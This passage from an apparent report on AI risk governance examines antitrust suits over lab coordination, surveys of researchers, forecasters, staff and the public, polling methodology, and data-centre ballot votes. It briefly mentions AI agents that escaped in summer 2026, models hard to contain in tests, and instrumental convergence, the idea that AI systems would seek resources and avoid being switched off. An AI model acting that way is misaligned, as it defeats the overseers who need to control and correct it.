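There is a good reason to keep some of the framework secret, because a developer who knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to pass them, and attackers might learn something from the tests. But the government could have published ordinary details such as how to apply, how long a review takes, and who sees a company's confidential data. The unfair effect does not prove that officials had an unfair motive, since officials who wanted to test the most capable models would naturally talk to the few companies that make them, with the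 same result for everyone else.

### Two kinds of lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to compete less, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Their main evidence is the exchange of public statements on 12 September, along with the July statement by laboratory staff.

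American antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, and similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement. The plaintiffs will therefore have to persuade the court that a series of essays and social media posts amounted to one. They may also struggle to show that they lost anything if the companies never slowed down. Even a weak case could make lawyers nervous, though, and this one challenges the kind of coordination that would solve the problem of no company daring to slow down first.

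Amodei had foreseen the antitrust risk and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, does not remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil prices, that officials' approval does not protect competitors unless Congress has authorised it.

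Companies also face the opposite kind of lawsuit. The nonprofits that sued in November to halt frontier development quoted the leaders' own warnings against them. A company concerned mainly with liability would therefore have good reason to avoid both warning the public and publicly agreeing with its rivals, yet several leaders did both of these things on the same day in September. This is some evidence that they sincerely believed their warnings, although they may have judged that looking responsible was worth the legal risk.

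Anthropic's share prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fear of liability explains this warning better than sincere concern does. Securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers would have wanted the warning whatever the founders believed.

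## What experts and decision-makers believe and how it is measured

Company leaders who warn about AI in public may adjust what they say because lawyers, investors and rivals are listening. Surveys avoid some of this pressure by asking many people the same question in private. But most surveys cover one group at a time, and AI researchers, forecasters, officials and company staff have mostly answered different questions, so there is no single "expert opinion" to report.

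### Two surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in autumn 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The following summer O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London (UCL), ran a larger one, which they report in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
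|---|---|---|
| **Who could take part** | Authors of recent papers at six leading AI conferences and journals | Authors of AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2020 to early 2024 |
| **Answers** | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| **Response rate** | About 15% | 7.6% |
| **Question** | How likely AI is to cause human extinction, or disempowerment that is about as severe and permanent | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
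| **Result** | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 3% named existential risk |

UCL's response rate is generous, because it counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 researchers UCL invited, 5.3% finished.

The two results can both be true because UCL asked researchers for their single biggest worry. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reflects a common misreading of UCL's 3% as the share who worry at all. That 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It put "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) in separate categories,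 so a broader definition would give between 4% and 10%.

Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. In the UCL survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special insight into the future and hides how unsure they are. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. UCL's open question avoids this problem but gives a government less information, because researchers can name a worry without saying how likely or how bad they think it is.

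Both surveys predate the escapes of summer 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", replying to a forum post that asked for newer data, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the UCL survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). Opinion may well have hardened since 2024, but these figures can't show it, because someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow down.

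### Who answers

A survey with a 15% response rate can misrepresent what researchers believe if their views affect whether they answer. Suppose 20% of researchers are seriously worried about extinction, and 25% of them answer, compared with 12.5% of the rest. The response rate is then 15%, but a third of respondents are seriously worried. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers are too busy to answer or think surveys are pointless.

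*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. The audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same extinction question as the AI researchers. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The main reason is probably that people who go to such an event are already worried, though the audience also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing a number.

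Specialists in AI risk are also self-selected, since few people spend years on a danger they consider trivial. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85%, which suggests that the risks overlap heavily or that the experts were picturing something much milder than extinction. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, and 12 in government.

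### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups, so their survey provides unusually good evidence on wording.

One group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. The second group had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more remote. The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Researchers who had to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers that put it 17 years away, while those who had to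 give the chance for particular years gave answers that put it 34 years away.

The extinction question had a similar problem. Some researchers got a narrower version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. If the choice between odds and percentages affects researchers' answers even a fraction as much as it affects the public's, part of the 5% also comes from the format.

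In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some of the AI Impacts questions told researchers to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not all of them believe. This is a good reason not to quote the answers to those questions as plain forecasts. The objection applies less to the 5% figure, because the extinction question did not include that assumption.

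### What a 5% chance of extinction means

The median and mean differ so much because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If ten researchers put the risk at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, almost exactly as in the real survey. Without the researcher who said 80%, the mean falls to 9.2% but the median stays at 5%.

Choosing between the median and the mean can decide a policy. In the earlier example about losses from acting too early or too late, gathering information first was best up to a probability of 14.2%, and restricting AI immediately was best above that. A government that used the researchers' median would gather information first, while one that used their mean would restrict AI immediately. The mean is the natural choice for calculating expected losses without knowing which researchers are right, but it gives a lot of weight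 to a few people, some of whom may have answered carelessly.

It's also unclear what the number measures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an unprecedented event has no past record from which to calculate odds. Treating 5% as a willingness to bet at odds of 19 to 1 doesn't help, because nobody could collect the winnings. The figure therefore reflects only how strongly a researcher believes something. One researcher may have built a careful model, while another may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

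*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also points out that "doom" can refer to different events, including extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader existential catastrophe. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but much weaker evidence that it is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

### Forecasts that someone can score

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute picked the experts for their standing, so their answers describe the panel and not any wider profession. But because the same people answer each time, different answers a year later mean that they have changed their minds.

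The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Panellists predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

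The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and expected that to happen around 2050 if it happened at all. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a very good human professional, at no more than five times the cost. Using the panel's agreement as the test makes the question possible to settle, but it rewards experts for predicting their colleagues' opinions as well as for predicting AI.

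The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake over that distinction in 2025. It had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of the panel to exaggerate it, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its wording.

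Other LEAP questions have numerical answers. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In the panel's fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a 2026 score of 14% on a coding benchmark, and a model reached 33%.

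The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also greatly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. They expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list.

Experts can learn from mistakes like these, but not from their forecasts of extinction. Even when a question does get an answer, the Brier score hardly penalises errors about small probabilities. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 0.5% scores 0.000025. Both scores are excellent, so forecasters who want to win have little reason to work out which probability is right. But the difference between 5% and 0.5% may matter more than anything else in the forecast to a government weighing the risk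 of a catastrophe.

### Officials and legislators

There is much less evidence about what decision-makers believe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. A majority supported federal oversight of AI. Democrats supported regulation more strongly, but a majority of Republicans had come to support it by the second wave. Many officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These results help with questions such as how a city should use AI, but local officials have almost no power over how companies train frontier models.

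Newer surveys cover specialists in security and foreign affairs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Experts who expect institutions to fall behind could want stricter rules, lighter rules or better-staffed agencies. Neither group is a sample of decision-makers.

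National legislators are hard to survey because few reply, and an aide may fill in the form for those who do. Their votes are often better evidence, since everyone votes on the same text. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws showed that almost no senator was willing to defend the moratorium. But it didn't show their reasons, since a senator worried about AI could have voted the same way as one who only wanted to protect states' powers.

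### Company staff and open letters

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some insiders thought the problem was fixable and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

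Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the two companies. That is a lot for a news story, but it isn't a survey, which would select people by some rule from a list of the whole group, ask them all the same question and report how many refused. Mills's sources knew about the internal debates and were willing to talk to a reporter, and worried employees have more reason to do that than contented ones. A reporter could easily find two dozen sources among thousands of employees whether 5% or 80% of the staff shared their fears.

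Reporting can still establish things a survey would miss. If several well-placed people independently say a model was hard to contain in tests, that is good evidence about the model, whatever their colleagues think.

Individual insiders sometimes describe what their colleagues believe. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was in a good position to know, but people tend to discuss their fears with colleagues who share them. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment stress-testing there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). This is one well-informed person's estimate, and nobody can infer a company average from it.

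Open letters involve more people but have a similar problem, because we don't know how many people considered signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by laboratory staff, lists 1,171 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. The listed signatories would be 39% of those who considered signing if that group numbered 3,000, but only 12% if it numbered 10,000. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or never seen the letter, and there was no opposing letter for them to sign.

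Organisers also word a letter so that many people can accept it. This one asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, saying that survival required coordinating to slow down. The signature count does not distinguish between these views. It shows that, at a minimum, more than a thousand people in the industry would publicly support the letter's fairly modest request.

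Leaders' statements are even harder to interpret as evidence of what they believe. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes the warnings alongside the companies' releases and share offerings. A chief executive may fully believe a warning but still chooses when to give it and to whom. A confidential survey of company staff, run by an outsider with a full list of employees, would be much more informative than any of this.

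### Where experts disagree and why

AI researchers agree more about some policies than about the future. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey broadly supported giving safety research higher priority but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In the UCL survey, 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% did not. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

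Where people work seems to explain a little of this. In the UCL survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Self-interest might explain that, or optimists may be more inclined to join companies. The finding seems inconsistent with the reports of frightened staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the survey's company category covered every kind of firm, and its respondents answered two years earlier.

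Expecting AGI seems to make some researchers afraid and others impatient. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Different timelines do not seem to be the main cause of disagreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters remained when they were told to assume very capable AI.

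The most direct study of the question is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

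Field's result could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or equally that worried people look for the arguments while those who find the subject implausible never start reading. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Months of debate in the tournament changed few minds, which gives some reason to doubt that ignorance is the main problem.

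## What the public believes and how it differs from expert opinion

Most people know much less about AI than the researchers and forecasters who answer expert surveys. But the public would bear most of the harm if AI went badly, and elected governments can't ignore public opinion for long. Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026, and the results depended a good deal on who took part and which answers the pollsters offered.

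### Probability samples and opt-in panels

In a probability sample, the pollster chooses people at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. It surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024. About 11% of the people Pew had approached answered the recruitment survey, 73% of those it then invited joined the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 91% of the active members in the sample answered (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The overall response rate was therefore about 3%.

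Pew gives extra weight to groups that took part less often, so the sample matches the country in education, race, party and other respects. This weighting can't correct for any difference in attitude between people who answer polls and otherwise similar people who don't.

Opt-in panels have a worse problem. Anyone may join, usually for small rewards, and some members click through the questions without reading them. In 2022 Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the adults under 30 said yes. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3% agreed (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Our World in Data).

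Careless answers distort estimates of rare beliefs much more than estimates of common ones. If 5% of a panel says yes to everything, a belief that nobody holds will appear to have 5% support, while one held by 64% of the other respondents will appear to have about 66%. An opt-in poll is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people hold an unusual view about AI, but it may be tolerable for a majority view.

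A clear majority of Americans said that AI is developing too fast in each of three polls, which can be roughly compared. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Pew's panel said so in February 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in a September probability poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher figure, 71%, in a May poll by the Economist and YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel.

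### What the choice of answers does

Roser compared five 2026 probability surveys of Americans by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. The gap varied greatly, partly because some pollsters offered a middle answer.

Pew asked in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, without offering a middle answer, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

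The Pew and Quinnipiac results may describe much the same public. If two thirds of Pew's middle group leaned towards excitement when pressed, about 34% would be positive, as in the Quinnipiac poll. Citing Pew's 9% as the share of Americans who see any good in AI would be misleading. The two questions also measure different things, since someone can feel uneasy about a technology and still expect it to be useful.

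YouGov (2026) let people choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" was chosen by 54% and "concerned" by 47%, but some of these people may also have been curious.

Change over time is easier to measure because a pollster can repeat the same question. When Pew first asked about excitement and concern over AI in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. Pew introduced that version with a short definition of AI, so the comparison is not perfect, but the change in wording seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

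People may also say they are concerned about something they would never have brought up themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without suggesting answers. Through 2025 hardly anyone named AI, although about half the public told Pew that it worried them more than it excited them. AI has probably become more prominent since then. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become an issue in major races before the midterm elections.

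A legislator can use prompted survey questions to learn whether a bill would be popular, but unprompted questions are better for judging whether any voters would change their vote over it.

### Extinction and the pace of development

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports responses to the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

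Roser concludes from a poll that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. The poll's wording supports this only if "risk" includes very small risks. The question includes both "could" and "potentially", and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. The poll also followed a summer of news about escaped AI agents. The poll is good evidence that most Americans don't dismiss the danger, but not that they think a catastrophe is likely.

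When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most Americans still worry about models acting on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Concern varies by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

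Support for slowing AI development is broad, but its level depends on the alternatives a poll offers. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The year before, two campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute (2025) and Demand Progress (2025), asked about stricter measures. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that mentioned the race with other countries.

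| Pollster or sponsor | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac University Poll** | Four options for the pace of development | 30% would stop "until their safety can be evaluated"; 47% would slow down |
| **Quinnipiac University Poll** | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support; 9% oppose |
| **Future of Life Institute** | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two thirds support |
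| **Demand Progress** | Whether companies must prove safety before release | 76% yes; 12% no; 12% unsure |
| **Balara** | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful; 20% rapid |

The 30% support for stopping and the two-thirds support for a pause can be consistent, because someone whose first choice is to slow down may still accept a pause when it is the only measure offered. A campaigner can therefore report twice as much support for stopping by leaving out the option to slow down.

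The Demand Progress question comes close to the strong precautionary principle, but it leaves out how much proof companies would need and what people might have to give up. The 76% in favour endorsed the general idea of testing before release, which is weak evidence that they would support a particular law.

Americans also want the government to act on AI but have little faith that it will do so well. About eight in ten told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of adults in Pew's February survey distrusted the government to regulate AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Independent standards may be so popular partly because they appear to rely on neither politicians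 nor company leaders.

### Views outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that 50% of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries surveyed. South Korea had the lowest figure, 16%.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares how people in more than 30 countries responded to eight statements about AI. People in Indonesia and China were very positive, while Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement. Japan's result is hard to interpret because one of the statements is about being nervous. If Japanese respondents agreed less with both the hopeful and the fearful statements, they may have weaker opinions or be less inclined to agree with any statement. In poorer countries, international online surveys also tend to reach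 mainly educated city dwellers, which could make those countries look keener on AI than they are.

People in countries where the public is hopeful about AI don't necessarily want less regulation. They may be hopeful because they expect their governments to handle AI well, or because they expect it to speed up economic growth. In Britain, where opinion is more mixed, 72% of respondents to a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

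### Where experts and the public differ

A fair comparison of public and expert opinion requires asking both groups the same questions at about the same time. McClain and colleagues did this in 2024, when Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts along with its panel of the public. The experts were authors and speakers from 21 conferences, ranging from academic machine learning meetings to trade shows.

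| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years** | 17% | 56% |
| **AI is more likely to benefit than harm me** | 24% | 76% |
| **AI will improve how people do their jobs** | 23% | 73% |
| **AI will lead to fewer jobs** | 64% | 39% |
| **AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans** | 35% | 20% |
| **The government will not go far enough in regulating AI** | About 60% | 56% |
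| **I have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly** | 59% | 55% |
| **I want more control over AI in my life** | 55% | 57% |

The public and AI experts differ greatly on AI's benefits and its effect on employment, but they hold similar views on regulation. Poor understanding of the technology can't fully explain why people want stricter rules, because most of the experts were optimistic about AI and still worried that the government would do too little to regulate it. The two groups also had similar worries about inaccurate information and biased decisions, and only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections.

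The experts' gender balance explains only a little of the gap between them and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

The experts' own interests may explain more of the difference. People who build AI for a living have good reason to expect it to benefit them, and people who think a technology is harmful are less likely to make a career of it. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working in business. The experts also know more about what AI can do, so their optimism could be partly justified. The survey can't separate these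 explanations.

Unfamiliarity with AI seems a less convincing explanation for the gap between public and expert opinion than it did in 2024, when a third of the public had ever used a chatbot, compared with 98% of the experts surveyed. By February 2026, about half of Americans were using chatbots. If using AI made people like it, opinion should have improved, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that opinion tilted negative even among younger adults. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, with an especially sharp drop among the young.

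The public is more pessimistic than experts about some jobs, but not all. 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts. About three quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The public was more worried than experts about jobs for musicians, teachers and doctors.

"Major harm to humans" is too vague to compare with the forecasts of extinction in surveys of AI researchers, because it could mean anything from a deadly accident to the end of humanity. The expert figures also predate the escapes of 2026. Most AI researchers in the November survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, so they and the public may now be fairly close on how fast it should proceed. But the two groups answered different questions, and finding out would require repeating Pew's comparison.

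### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some researchers object to public warnings about extinction because such warnings might distract people from the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

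Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were considerably more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It also supports Lazar's view that whether one concern displaces another is an empirical matter. But Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a few headlines immediately after people read them, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also don't test what committees do, which was part of Nordmann's complaint. People can rate any number of problems as serious, but a legislature can debate only a few bills and a funder has a fixed budget.

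### The data centre votes

Poll answers have no direct consequences, so it is useful to look also at how people vote. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC figures reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

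Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac survey in which 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) were prominent among the reasons people gave.

According to Capital B, opponents in the November campaigns cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Their votes therefore shouldn't be read as support for slowing AI out of fear that it might escape human control. A resident who wants AI to advance as fast as possible could still vote against a noisy building next door that raises the electricity bill. Some voters may also have had broader fears about AI, but a yes-or-no ballot doesn't record their reasons.

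The towns also weren't a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. We therefore can't infer from the results how the average American town would vote. Still, local opposition is strong enough to win elections, and enough of these wins could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, whether or not voters intended that.

People can use chatbots and still want the government to slow AI development for everyone, just as a driver can support stricter limits on pollution. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and does nothing measurable to slow frontier AI. So even if half of Americans use chatbots, that does not necessarily mean they are less worried than they tell pollsters.

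### Whose judgement should count

The case for relying on experts is strongest on questions of fact. The public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on whether a pollster asks for odds or percentages, so a government that used an opinion poll to estimate the risk would be basing its policy largely on how the question was asked.

Even if AI experts can estimate a risk better than the public, that doesn't give them the right to impose it. A surgeon knows better than the patient how likely an operation is to be fatal, but the patient decides whether to have it. An AI researcher who thinks a 5% chance of extinction is worth taking for new medicines has made a moral judgement about other people's lives, and studying machine learning doesn't make someone better at that. Three quarters of the experts in Pew's survey also expected to gain personally from AI, compared with a quarter of the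 public.

Medical consent works because each patient can refuse, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. If everyone had to agree before a company trained a model, any single person could veto it, so in practice consent has to mean a majority decision through elections and legislatures. Even that leaves out most of the people at risk. American voters would be deciding for Indonesians, who seem much more hopeful about AI, and for people not yet born.

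Experts and the public may also mean different things by risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of annual deaths. The students and League members also cared whether people had chosen the danger, whether scientists understood it, and whether it could kill many people at once.

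Sunstein would treat much of this fear as a mistake, and the deaths that followed Japan's nuclear shutdown show how much harm it can do. But some of it is reasonable, since disasters that could kill everyone at once also deserve special weight under the ruin argument.

One compromise is to let experts estimate how likely a harm is and how much of it a restriction would prevent, while the public and its representatives decide how bad the harm would be and what they would give up to avoid it. This seems broadly right, though the two roles overlap. Experts' estimates differ widely, so someone has to choose which to act on, and that choice depends partly on how cautious they want to be.

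Ordinary polls are a poor way for the public to contribute to governing AI. Americans want AI to slow down, but Fox News (2026) found voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Slowing down without letting a rival country take the lead would probably require coordination, so some people must support the goal while opposing the likely means. When pollsters ask about the two separately, respondents don't have to confront this conflict.

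Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are meant to deal with this. The organisers survey a random sample, give some or all of its members balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a few days to talk in small groups and question experts from different sides. They then repeat the survey. Unlike a citizens' assembly, the group doesn't have to agree on recommendations, and the change in individual answers is the main result.

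Deliberative polls can change participants' opinions substantially. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies held eight such polls on how to meet future demand. The average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and Texas went on to build more wind power than any other state. In 2023, Stanford researchers and Meta ran a deliberative poll on AI with 1,545 people from four countries, but it covered how chatbots should behave, not how fast companies should develop frontier models.

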